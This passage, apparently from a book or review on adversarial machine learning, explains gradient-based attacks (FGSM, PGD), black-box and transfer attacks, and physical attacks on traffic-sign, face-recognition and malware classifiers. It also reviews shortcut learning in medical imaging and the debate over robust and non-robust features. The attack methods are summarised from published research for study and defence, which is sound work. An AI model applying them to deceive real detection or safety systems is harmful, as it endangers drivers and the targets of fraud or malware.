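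*Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) tested the whole family of measures that includes L0, L2 and L∞ in a behavioural study and found that none of them fits human perception. Of 32 papers it surveyed, 27 had used one of these measures. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) had people judge whether pairs of images differed. A distance that compares how an image network processes the two images followed their answers closely (a correlation of 0.94). Even with an untrained network, this distance matched their answers better than L2 did.

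Considering only small changes is a bigger problem for defenders than for attackers. Gilmer and colleagues accept that a sufficiently small change is invisible, so an attack that succeeds with one has found a real disagreement between the model and people. But even if every such attack fails, the model may still misclassify the picture when it is shifted by one pixel.

### Thousands of small changes that add up

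It may seem odd that a change too faint to notice could alter a label at all. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed how it happens in a linear classifier, whose score, like PolyScore's, is a weighted sum of its inputs. Adding *δ* to the input changes the score by

*w*₁*δ*₁ + *w*₂*δ*₂ + … + *wₙδₙ*.

If each change *δᵢ* can be at most *ε* in size, the attacker raises the score most by changing every input by the full *ε*, increasing inputs with positive weights and decreasing those with negative weights. The effects then add up without cancelling, and the score rises by *εmn*, where *m* is the average absolute value of the weights and *n* is the number of inputs.

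Suppose a classifier for CIFAR-10 pictures has 3,072 inputs, each with a weight of size 0.01. With a budget of 8/255, the aligned change moves the score by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96. If a coin toss decides the direction of each change instead, the terms mostly cancel. The average effect is then zero, and the typical effect (one standard deviation) is √3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.017. Both changes alter every colour value by the same amount, but the aligned change has about 55 times the typical effect of the random one.

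Whether a drop of 0.96 flips the label depends on the probability the classifier assigned to it. If the score is the logarithm of the odds, as in PolyScore, the drop divides the odds by about 2.6. A label with a probability of 70 percent falls to 47 percent and flips, whereas a typical random change lowers it only to 69.6 percent. A label with a probability of 95 percent falls only to about 88 percent, and flipping it would require weights a little more than three times as large.

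With weights of equal size, the advantage of an aligned change over a random one is the square root of the number of inputs. It would be about 2.2 for the five features of an early PolyScore version and about 388 for the 150,528 colour values of a 224 × 224 pixel photograph. An examinee with only a few reactions has to change at least one of them substantially, while an attacker with a photograph can spread the change over so many values that each changes very little.

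Goodfellow and colleagues tested aligned changes on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6 percent. The changes raised the error rate to 99 percent. Each pixel could change by up to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is clearly visible, but people can still read the digits. Random noise was also of little use as a defense. Two neural networks trained on randomly altered digits still misclassified 86 and 90 percent of the attacked digits.

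### Following the gradient

A neural network has no single weight for each pixel, because the effect of one pixel depends on the others. For any particular image, however, a computer can work out how fast the loss would rise or fall if each pixel became slightly brighter. This list of slopes is the gradient, written ∇*L*, and the calculation that trains the network also delivers it cheaply. Goodfellow and colleagues used the signs of the slopes as they had used the signs of the weights:

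*x′* = *x* + *ε* · sign(∇*L*).

The fast gradient sign method takes a single step. With a limit of 0.25 on the change to each pixel, a neural network misread 89.4 percent of the altered digits and was on average 97.6 percent confident in its wrong answers. Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of such a simple method as evidence that neural networks behave much like linear classifiers. Later researchers have proposed other reasons why such inputs exist.

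The weakness of the method is that the slopes hold only near the original image. Some of them may have changed sign by the time the attacker reaches the edge of the budget. Projected gradient descent, the standard remedy, takes many small steps and recalculates the slopes after each one:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = Π( *x*ₜ + *α* · sign(∇*L*) ).

Here *α* is the step size, and Π is the projection, which returns the image to the nearest point within the budget whenever a step goes outside it. Suppose a colour value starts at 100, the budget is 8 and each step is 2. Four upward steps bring the value to 108. A fifth would bring it to 110, so the projection returns it to 108. If the slope later changes sign, the value can come down again, which is impossible with the one-step method.

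Mądry and colleagues worried that such a search might get stuck at a mediocre result, since the loss has many peaks. They ran it on individual images, starting from 100,000 random points, and found that the peaks were far apart but almost equally high. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, but conceded that a few isolated higher peaks could exist.

The number of steps still affects the result. One of their CIFAR-10 networks, trained on attacked images to make it more resistant, labelled 87.3 percent of unaltered images correctly. With a budget of 8, that fell to 56.1 percent after the one-step attack, 50.0 percent after seven steps and 45.8 percent after twenty. Testing with only the one-step attack would have overstated the network's accuracy under attack by about ten percentage points. Vassilev and colleagues describe a long series of published defences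 that looked strong because their inventors had tested them against weak attacks. One team got past 13 of them by designing an attack for each.

### Attacks without access to the model's workings

The attacker needs the model itself to calculate a gradient directly. NIST calls this a white-box attack, in which the attacker knows everything about the system. In a black-box attack, he knows little or nothing about it and can at most submit inputs and read the answers. In a gray-box attack, he has partial knowledge, for example of the model's design but not its weights.

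Some systems return a confidence score along with the label. The attacker can then shift an image slightly in one direction, shift it the opposite way, and estimate the slope from the difference between the two scores. Testing each of 3,072 values separately would take 6,144 queries for a single gradient, so practical methods test changes to many values at once. If the system returns only a label, the attacker can start from an image that the system already labels wrongly and move towards the original in small steps, staying on the wrong side of the decision boundary. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

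An attacker can also use few or no queries to the target by training a substitute model for the same task, running a white-box attack on it, and submitting the resulting input to the target. Such attacks often work even when the two models differ in design and training data, an effect researchers call transfer.

The linear case shows why an attack can work even when the substitute is a poor copy of the target. Suppose the substitute's weights match the target's in sign for only 60 percent of the 3,072 inputs. A change aligned with the substitute pushes the target's score the intended way on 60 percent of the inputs and the wrong way on the other 40 percent, for a net shift of 0.2 × 0.96 ≈ 0.19. That is a fifth of the full effect, but still 11 times the effect of a typical random change.

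Vassilev and colleagues report that different models learn decision boundaries that partly coincide, which is likely when the models learn the same task from similar data. Whether an attack transfers from a substitute model to the target also depends on how vulnerable the target is and how complex the substitute is. Universal perturbations are single patterns that change the label of most images when an attacker adds them, and they also transfer between network designs.

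Transferred attacks are weaker than direct ones, though, and can fail almost completely. Mądry and colleagues attacked their resistant CIFAR-10 network with seven-step changes calculated on other networks. Changes from a second network with the same resistant training reduced its accuracy to 64.2 percent, compared with 50.0 percent under direct attack. Changes from a network with ordinary training reduced it only to 86.0 percent, barely below its accuracy on unaltered images.

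### What an attacker has to preserve

Few real attackers care whether their input stays close to some original. Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by what they have to preserve.

| What the attacker must preserve | Example |
|---|---|
| The exact appearance of a given original | No convincing case found |
| The content of a given original | A pirated broadcast of a boxing match, which viewers will watch even if it is cropped |
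| An unsuspicious appearance | A disguise that has to get past both a face-recognition camera and the guards |
| A function or message | Spam that still advertises something, malware that still runs |
| Nothing | Any object that unlocks a stolen phone |

A small perturbation budget describes only the first row, and Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service that fit that row but found none. In the other rows, the pixel distance between two images has little to do with how much effort an attack takes.

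Criminals seem to know that a model and a person can read the same image differently. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. The study's researchers identified 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 pages that the detector's image classifier was uncertain about. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, and had not used optimisation.

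### Road signs

An attack on a car's camera has to work at many distances and angles and in changing light. Attackers therefore optimise the average result over many simulated views, a technique called expectation over transformation. Researchers have put stickers on stop signs to make a classifier miss or misread them. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial system, but for years almost all the evidence came from research models.

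In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four recent car models from leading brands. They rebuilt three published attacks that hide a sign from the camera and calculated each one on two substitute models. They then drove the cars past the altered stop signs and speed limit signs on the roof of a car park. Counting only the signs each car could read, there were 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and substitute model, and they tried each one three times.

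| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Combinations that fooled a car |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 (2018) | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB (2019) | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE (2022) | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

The attack worked every time in two of the 30 combinations, both against the stop-sign detection of the same car, and failed every time in the other 28. The overall success rate was 6.67 percent, compared with an average of 51.6 percent in the original papers, and the attack with the best published results failed against every car. The rebuilt attacks may have differed from the originals, whose code was not public, although they did about as well as the originals or better on the research models they were designed for.

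Wang and colleagues suggest that one cause is a feature they found in three of the four cars. After detecting a sign, these cars store its type and position until they have driven past it. Detecting the sign for one second was enough for the car to store it, even if the sign then disappeared for a minute. An attack that hides a sign must therefore succeed at every moment when the car could detect it, while an attack that makes a false sign appear has to succeed only once.

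Suppose there are ten such moments and they are independent. A hiding attack with a 90 percent chance of success at each moment has an overall chance of 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. An appearing attack with a 10 percent chance at each has an overall chance of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. Successive camera frames resemble one another, so the real gap is probably narrower. When Wang and colleagues recalculated earlier results in a similar way, some hiding attacks with published success rates of about 50 to 90 percent fell to 6.6 percent or less.

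But the stored detections can't explain which cars resisted. The only car that didn't store them resisted every attack, and the car on which two attacks worked did store them. Poor transfer of the attacks from the substitute models explains the results at least as well.

Appearing attacks have since become much more successful. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to design pictures that look like logos or graffiti but that sign detectors read as traffic signs. An attacker could print them on a billboard, a T-shirt or the back of a van. Across different distances, angles, light conditions and signs, the pictures succeeded 83.3 percent of the time on average, and 97 percent of the time against the commercial systems of two leading car brands. On a test platform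 for complete driving systems, they caused an unnecessary emergency stop every time.

Ma and colleagues also checked what people saw, whereas many attack papers rely on a limit on how much the image changes. An earlier method based on an image generator had often left the word "STOP" legible, and 68 percent of participants took its pictures for real traffic signs. In those cases people and the model both saw a sign, so the method had not found an input that they read differently.

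Gilmer and colleagues object that an attacker has little reason to use stickers when he could knock a stop sign over or put a bag over it. That takes no expertise and works on every car, and designers of self-driving cars must allow for missing signs anyway. The objection is strong against attacks that hide a sign but weaker against Ma and colleagues' pictures, because a fake stop sign on a billboard would attract attention and a logo would not.

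### Faces

An attacker may want to stop a face-recognition camera from matching him to his own record (dodging) or make it match him to someone else (impersonation). An early attack could do either with printed spectacle frames. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) lists later attacks that use stickers, make-up, 3D-printed masks and projected light patterns. It adds that make-up attacks have been hard to transfer to real settings, and that physical attacks often require special equipment or a separate optimisation for each person.

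Recent attacks have improved, mostly against research models. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) describes a patch designed on one well-known face model that also deceived a second, unseen model with a high success rate. But the physical trial involved only ten people in controlled indoor conditions and included no commercial system, and a human observer would probably notice the patch. *From Pixels to Reality* (2026) tested dodging patches, displayed on a phone screen, against commercial recognition services and a real camera. The patches outperformed earlier attacks.

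*Ghost Attack* (2026) borrows a nineteenth-century stage illusion in which a reflection makes a figure seem to appear on stage. The attack happens between the face and the camera, without anyone touching either. It got impostors past five open-source face models and software that checks for blended or fake faces, though its success rate varied from model to model.

Gilmer and colleagues argue that if a guard is present, an impostor would do better with a good prosthetic disguise, which deceives the guard as well as the camera. If there is no guard, he has no need to look normal. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the identity-checking service ID.me recorded more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks, presented deepfakes, or used pictures and videos of somebody else to claim unemployment benefits fraudulently. US prosecutors later described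 a man who used wigs to help get fake driving licences past the same service.

### Malware

Antivirus companies increasingly use classifiers that judge a program file without running it. Nobody looks at the file, so an attacker can change its appearance freely, but the altered program must still run and do the same harm. Researchers therefore distinguish feature-space attacks, which change only the list of numbers the classifier receives, from problem-space attacks, which change the file itself. A feature-space attack may produce a list that no working program would produce.

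An altered malware file may still run but no longer do what the original did. *Tarallo* (2025) reports that altered malware kept its function in 89 percent of cases when it was run. Some of the other cases may have differed by chance, since a program does not always behave the same way twice.

*PhantomCall* (2026) reports an attack that needs only a detector's scores and changes a program's structure in ways meant to preserve its behaviour. It evaded three research detectors in 85 to 100 percent of cases. Of the altered files the researchers checked, 86 to 97 percent kept their original behaviour.

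Attacks that evade research detectors do not always evade commercial antivirus products. *Adversarial Malware Generation in Linux ELF Binaries via Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (2026) surveys several attacks. One evaded a research classifier 54 percent of the time but leading antivirus engines only 2.3 percent of the time on average. Another evaded three top products between 32 and 48 percent of the time, and a third attack succeeded up to 85 percent of the time.

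The choice of product probably explains part of this spread. In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026), most of ten leading antivirus products resisted the altered files well, but some of the other engines on VirusTotal, a service that checked files with 70 engines at the time, let many through. Commercial products also combine classifiers with older methods, such as lists of known malware, so fooling the classifier may not be enough.

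A defender can look for traces of the alteration itself but, like a polygraph examiner setting a threshold, must trade missed detections against false alarms. The simple structural checks in *PhantomCall* caught every altered file but also flagged between 9.5 and 17.4 percent of harmless ones. On a computer with 1,000 harmless programs, that would mean 95 to 174 false alarms.

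## The view that classifiers use real patterns people ignore

A gradient search can find a change that flips a label, but it doesn't explain why such changes exist. On one view, they alter real patterns in the data that, like the features people use, predict the label on ordinary inputs. Training rewards a classifier for relying on these patterns. People ignore them because they either can't see them or don't think they're relevant to the category.

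Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, gave the best-known defence of this view. They start from the fact that engineers usually train a classifier only to be accurate. Suppose there are two classes, with the label *y* equal to +1 or −1, and the score is a weighted sum of features *φ*₁, *φ*₂ and so on. The simplest loss in their model is then

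*L* = −average of *y* · (*b* + *w*₁*φ*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*φ*₂(*x*) + …).

Training lowers *L* by giving weight to any feature that tends to have the same sign as the label. The formula does not depend on whether a person would recognise the feature or how easily someone could tamper with it. Ilyas and colleagues write that ears are "no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature".

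The pattern is easiest to identify when it is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but fails when conditions change. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) lists "Clever Hans behavior" as another name for relying on shortcuts. The name comes from a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's posture.

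### Recognising the hospital

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes a network trained on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health. On new X-rays from the same two places, its accuracy index was 0.931, where 0.5 would be chance. On X-rays from Indiana the index was 0.815, but that set had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.745 to 0.885.

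The index also fell when Zech and colleagues tested the network on each of its home hospitals separately, to 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. The drop suggests that the network was partly recognising hospitals, not only pneumonia. About 34 percent of the Mount Sinai X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2 percent of the NIH ones, so ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, without looking at the lungs, would give an index of 0.861 on the combined set.

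The team trained another network to check whether the hospital could be identified from an X-ray. That network was right for more than 99.9 percent of the X-rays from both hospitals. A map of the image regions that influenced it most highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture. Removing the token would have done little to hide the hospital, because most regions of an NIH X-ray were enough on their own to identify it.

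Zech and colleagues then built five training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was among each hospital's patients. Every set had 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5 percent.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | Accuracy index, same hospitals | Accuracy index, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
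| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When a patient's hospital didn't help predict pneumonia, the network did about equally well in Indiana and at the hospitals it was trained on. When the hospital did help, the network scored higher at the training hospitals and lower in Indiana. Ordinary overfitting can't explain this, because the training hospitals' scores came from patients the network hadn't seen in training, and the hospital really did predict pneumonia in those patients.

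*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) describes a more extreme case. Researchers had trained several early COVID-19 detectors on positive X-rays from one collection and negative X-rays from another, so any systematic difference between the collections predicted the disease perfectly. DeGrave and colleagues trained a detector the same way, and it lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals.

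They first mapped which pixels influenced the detector's score, and the maps often highlighted the markers that label the left or right side of the body. Such maps only suggest a cause, so they swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The detector's odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive image and rose by a factor of about a million for the negative one. Almost none of 1,000 swaps of random patches had as large an effect.

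According to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, shortcuts are a major reason a review one year into the COVID-19 pandemic found a lack of clinically viable models. Better data can remove some shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that image sharpness and contrast revealed the diagnosis in a public COVID-19 collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals.

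Testing a classifier at another hospital will not expose every shortcut, because some shortcuts work at every hospital. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat with a chest tube. The tube is real evidence of a collapsed lung, but it is not part of the condition. A network that relies on the tube may be accurate in any hospital that treats such patients, yet miss untreated patients, for whom the diagnosis matters most.

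A person can see a chest tube, but *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) reports that networks also exploit cues that are not obvious to people. For instance, medical images can carry traces of a patient's age, sex or race, which may predict the diagnosis in a particular data set.

### Texture and shape

For years texture was the standard example of a pattern that networks use and people ignore. In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues used software to make images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a boat with the texture of a chair. People mostly classified these images by shape, while convolutional networks, then the usual design for image classifiers, mostly classified them by texture.

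Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, found three flaws in that experiment. The "texture" often included recognisable pieces of the object's outline. It covered the background as well as the object, so the picture contained more texture than shape. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

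Their own test removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They disturbed the overall shape by cutting each picture into nine squares and shuffling them. Using 36 squares also broke up local shapes such as an ear or a wheel. They smoothed away texture with a filter that kept most edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to grey. Twenty people saw each picture for a fifth of a second. The table gives accuracy as a share of what the same viewer or network achieved on the original pictures.

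| | Overall shape disturbed | Local shape disturbed | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet50 (a common convolutional network), basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP, trained on pictures with captions | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The network with basic training depended far more on local shape than on texture, so Burgert and colleagues reject the idea that such networks are inherently biased towards texture. Removing texture still reduced its accuracy by 20 percent, compared with 2 percent for people, which partly supports the older claim. The shuffling may also have exaggerated the network's reliance on local shape, because it adds straight edges not found in ordinary photographs, and their unfamiliarity alone could confuse a network.

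Losing this example does not weaken the general view much, because its holders claim only that training rewards whatever predicts the label. When Burgert and colleagues trained the same network design on other kinds of images, it relied more on texture for satellite pictures, where fields and housing estates differ in texture, and more on colour for medical images. This would be expected if the data determine which features a network uses. But the training method matters too, since the two ResNet50 rows show different results for the same design and the same photographs.

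### Useful and robustly useful features

Ilyas and colleagues wanted to show that the same account covers adversarial examples, where the change is too small to notice. They define a feature as a function *φ* that turns an input into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The feature is *ρ*-useful if it agrees with the label on average, to at least the degree *ρ*:

average of *y* · *φ(x)* ≥ *ρ*, with *ρ* > 0.

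It is *γ*-robustly useful if it still agrees after an attacker has made the most damaging change *δ* that the budget allows:

average of [the minimum over *δ* of *y* · *φ(x + δ)*] ≥ *γ*, with *γ* > 0.

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. It helps the classifier label ordinary inputs correctly, but an attacker can alter it to cause a wrong label.

Ilyas and colleagues work this out for classes that follow normal distributions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier tells cats (+1) from dogs (−1) using two independent measurements. An ear measurement averages +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1. A measurement of a faint fur pattern averages +0.1 for cats and −0.1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Using either measurement alone, the classifier is right 84 percent of the time, and after scaling both have a usefulness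 of about 0.71.

The most accurate classifier weights each measurement by its average divided by its variance, so the ears get a weight of 1 and the fur a weight of 10. Using both, it is right 92 percent of the time. If an attacker moves the input by a distance of 0.2 and changes only a cat's ears, their average falls only from 1 to 0.8, and their usefulness drops to 0.57. If he changes only the fur by the same distance, its average falls from 0.1 to −0.1, which is the average for a dog, and its usefulness drops to −0.71.

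| | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ears and fur | 92% | 50% |
| Ears only | 84% | 79% |

The fur is vulnerable because a step of 0.2 is large relative to how much fur patterns vary, but by the attacker's measure of distance it is as small as a step of 0.2 in any other direction. Ilyas and colleagues prove that this mismatch causes the vulnerability in their model. They also show that training on attacked inputs makes the classifier treat directions such as the fur as if they varied more, which reduces their weight. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) offers a related explanation, that networks drop non-robust features under such training because each feature the attack flips adds to the loss.

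### A data set without the fragile patterns

If fragile patterns in the data cause the vulnerability, removing them should make an ordinarily trained network more robust. Ilyas and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes. They first trained a network on attacked images, so it presumably relied on robust features. For every training picture, say of a cat, they took another picture at random, say of a truck, and altered it until the robust network's final features had nearly the same values as for the cat. They labelled the result "cat". The features that the robust network did not use still came from the truck picture, which was chosen at random, so those features no longer predicted the label.

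They then trained a new network on these pictures in the ordinary way and tested it on the normal test images. As a control, they repeated the procedure using the features of an ordinary network. Robust accuracy in the table is accuracy on images altered by a straight-line distance of up to 0.25.

| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures, ordinary training | 95.3% | 4.5% |
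| Original pictures, training on attacked images | 90.8% | 82.5% |
| Pictures rebuilt from robust features, ordinary training | 85.4% | 48.2% |
| Pictures rebuilt from an ordinary network's features, ordinary training | 87.7% | 0.8% |

Changing only the training pictures raised robust accuracy from 4.5 to 48.2 percent, so the vulnerability depends at least partly on the data. But the new network was much less robust than the one its features came from, and critics have focused on that gap. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that networks trained on such pictures have little resistance to a stronger set of attacks, and concluded that the data can't be the only source of the problem.

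Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment and found the same gap. When an attack could change every colour value by up to 8/255, robust accuracy was 2.0 percent, compared with 61.6 percent for a network trained on attacked images. The 2.0 percent is lower than the earlier 48.2 percent partly because the attack could make larger changes. Moving all 3,072 values by 8/255 is a straight-line distance of 1.74, about seven times the earlier limit of 0.25.

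Crawford and colleagues explain the gap differently from Li and colleagues. Most of the successful attacks at 8/255 still manipulated predictive features, so the supposedly robust pictures must have contained fragile features. They suggest that a robust feature can consist of many fragile parts, which ordinary training picks out again. If so, the gap is not evidence against the view, but it does mean that nobody has yet filtered the fragile patterns out of a set of photographs.

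### Learning from labels that look wrong

In their other main experiment, Ilyas and colleagues altered every training image very slightly until an ordinary network assigned it a randomly chosen class, then stored the altered image under that label. A photograph of a dog might be stored as "cat", for example. The change allowed for each image was so small that, spread evenly, it would move each colour value by only about 2 on the scale of 0 to 255. To people, the results look like ordinary pictures with mostly wrong labels.

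Ilyas and colleagues trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on unaltered images with their correct labels. In another version of the experiment, they always used the next class on the list as the new label, so every dog was labeled "frog". They ran both versions on CIFAR-10, where random guessing would be right 10 percent of the time, and on a set of larger animal photographs in nine groups, where it would be right 11 percent of the time.

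| Training pictures | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, animal photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Originals with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, label always the next class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Because the labels were random, the objects that people see in the pictures didn't predict them. The pictures labelled "cat" had in common only the small change that made the first network classify them as "cat", so the new network had only that change to learn from.

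The new network labelled most of the unaltered test images correctly. The attack must therefore have added a pattern to the dogs that also appears in unaltered photographs of cats and helps to predict that they are cats. If the change had merely exploited a quirk in the first network's weights, the new network could still have learned to associate it with the label "cat", but it would have done no better than chance on the test images, because they would not contain that pattern.

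The version that uses the next class on the list as the label is an even harder test. A network that learned from what people see would call every dog a frog and get almost every test image wrong. The trained network got 43.7 percent right, so it often followed the faint pattern even though the visible object also reliably predicted its training labels.

This view would also explain why attacks transfer from a substitute model to a target. Two networks that learn from similar data will pick up similar fragile patterns, so a change that alters those patterns affects both. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on altered pictures made with one network. Attacks on that network most often fooled the designs that had learned most from the pictures.

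Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suggested that the attack might add faint traces of features people would recognise, such as a cat's ear. He found that such traces could explain at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy on pictures with random labels. This leaves less of the accuracy for fragile patterns to explain, but still a lot. The objection is also weaker when each picture is labelled as the next class, because a faint trace of a frog would have to compete with a clearly visible dog.

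Other researchers have got similar results. Crawford and colleagues reached 62.0 percent with random labels and 33.4 percent with the next class. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, reports that even the initially sceptical groups in a published discussion of the experiments replicated and largely extended the findings.

### Attacks that use no pattern

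In that discussion, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) showed that an attack can succeed without using any pattern that other networks share. Nakkiran took an ordinary gradient attack and added the condition, at each step, that ten other networks should keep giving the correct label. The table compares the two attacks for changes of up to 8/255 per colour value.

| | Ordinary attack | Nakkiran's attack |
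|---|---|---|
| Fools the target network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Fools a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Accuracy on unaltered images after training on the altered ones | 23.7% | 2.5% |

The last row repeats the experiment in which every dog is labeled "frog". A network trained on Nakkiran's altered pictures learned to call dogs frogs, as a person taught from the same pictures would have. His changes fooled the target classifier almost every time but contained nothing useful for classifying real photographs.

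Nakkiran also built a task in which, he argues, the data contain no fragile pattern. The images are almost entirely black or almost entirely white, with a little noise, and 10 percent of the training labels are wrong. Pixel values run from −1 to 1, and a simple rule could tolerate changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A network trained until it had memorised nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones, changed its answer for almost every test image after a change of 0.01. The network was robust if Nakkiran stopped training early, so overfitting caused the fragility.

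Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. Their paper says this in a footnote, although its title suggests otherwise. They argue that as long as fragile but useful patterns exist, repairing faults of Nakkiran's kind will not eliminate adversarial examples. In the last two rows of the table, other networks also learned nothing from the changes that didn't transfer to them. Ilyas and colleagues welcomed this link, which their account predicts.

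Nakkiran's results complicate another part of their reply, which reported that networks trained on the next-class pictures followed the faint pattern more often than the visible object. In his version with ordinary attacks of up to 8/255, the network followed the visible object on 40.4 percent of test images and the faint pattern on only 23.7 percent. When he limited the straight-line distance instead, it followed the faint pattern on 33.2 percent and the visible object on 27.3 percent. How often a network follows the faint pattern therefore depends on how the experimenter makes the pictures.

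Another objection is to the definition. Nakkiran points out that for any robust feature, one can construct a fragile one that agrees with it on all real data. For example, one could take the ear measurement and add a pixel pattern that has nothing to do with cats. The sum would still predict the label because of the ears, and an attacker could still reverse it by changing the pixels. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition includes such features. But a new network would learn nothing about real cats from an attack on those pixels, so these features can't explain the 63.3 percent. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the view than the definition is.

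Crawford and colleagues tried to measure how often each kind of attack occurs in practice. They trained four more networks of the same design from different random starting points and compared their average output before and after an attack on the original network. If the average hardly changed, the attack had probably exploited a fault in one network, and they called it an adversarial bug. If the average changed about as much as it does between real images of the two classes, the attack had altered a shared, predictive feature. The table gives the share of successful attacks in which the average changed by less than a tenth of that amount.

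| Largest change per colour value | Bugs, ordinary training | Bugs, sharpness-aware training |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Very weak attacks mostly used bugs, while attacks at the usual budget of 8/255 rarely did. The bugs were also fragile. After a small random rotation, crop or colour change, about 86 percent of images made with Nakkiran's method went back to their correct label, while 95 percent of images from ordinary attacks kept the wrong label.

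Sharpness-aware training, in the last column, favours weights that still work well when altered slightly. It removed many of the bugs, but the smallest change that altered a predictive feature stayed at about 3/255 per colour value, compared with about 13/255 after training on attacked images. This supports the reply to Nakkiran, since training can remove many bugs and leave the fragile features as fragile as before. The measurement has a weakness, however, because five networks of the same design, trained on the same pictures, could share a fault that has nothing to do with real cats or dogs, and Crawford and colleagues would count it as a feature.

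### Patterns that help with only one kind of training

Li and colleagues ask whether a pattern counts as real if only one kind of training can use it. In supervised training, a network learns from labelled pictures. In self-supervised training, it learns from the pictures alone, for instance by filling in hidden parts, and a simple classifier can then use what it has learned. Li and colleagues built one version of CIFAR-10 from robust features and another from fragile ones, and trained networks on each version in four ways. The table shows accuracy as a share of what the same kind of training achieves on the original pictures.

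| Kind of training | Robust features | Fragile features |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from labels | 88% | 91% |
| Matching altered copies of the same picture | 79% | 43% |
| Removing noise from pictures | 83% | 51% |
| Filling in hidden parts | 90% | 31% |

Fragile features worked as well as robust ones for learning from labels but much worse for the other kinds of training. On a harder set of pictures with 200 classes, the fragile features kept only 7 to 14 percent of the original performance in the three self-supervised kinds of training. Li and colleagues conclude that these features are shortcuts tied to one kind of training, and that truly useful features, such as those people use, should help with many kinds.

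A defender of the view can answer that this sets a different standard, because Ilyas and colleagues claimed only that the fragile features help predict labels. The 91 percent figure in the table confirms that claim. Li and colleagues extracted the features from a network that had learned from labels, so it makes sense that the features mainly help predict labels. But the result limits what "real" can mean here. The patterns carry information about the label but may carry little other information about the picture that a network can use, which may be one reason people don't use them. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* mentions another possible reason, that human eyes or minds can't pick up fine patterns spread across a whole image.

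Medical images provide a more practical test of whether the patterns are useful. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with wrong-looking labels on five sets of small medical images. A network trained only on altered tissue images reached 59 percent accuracy on unaltered ones, compared with 11 percent for guessing. For chest X-rays, it reached 82 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

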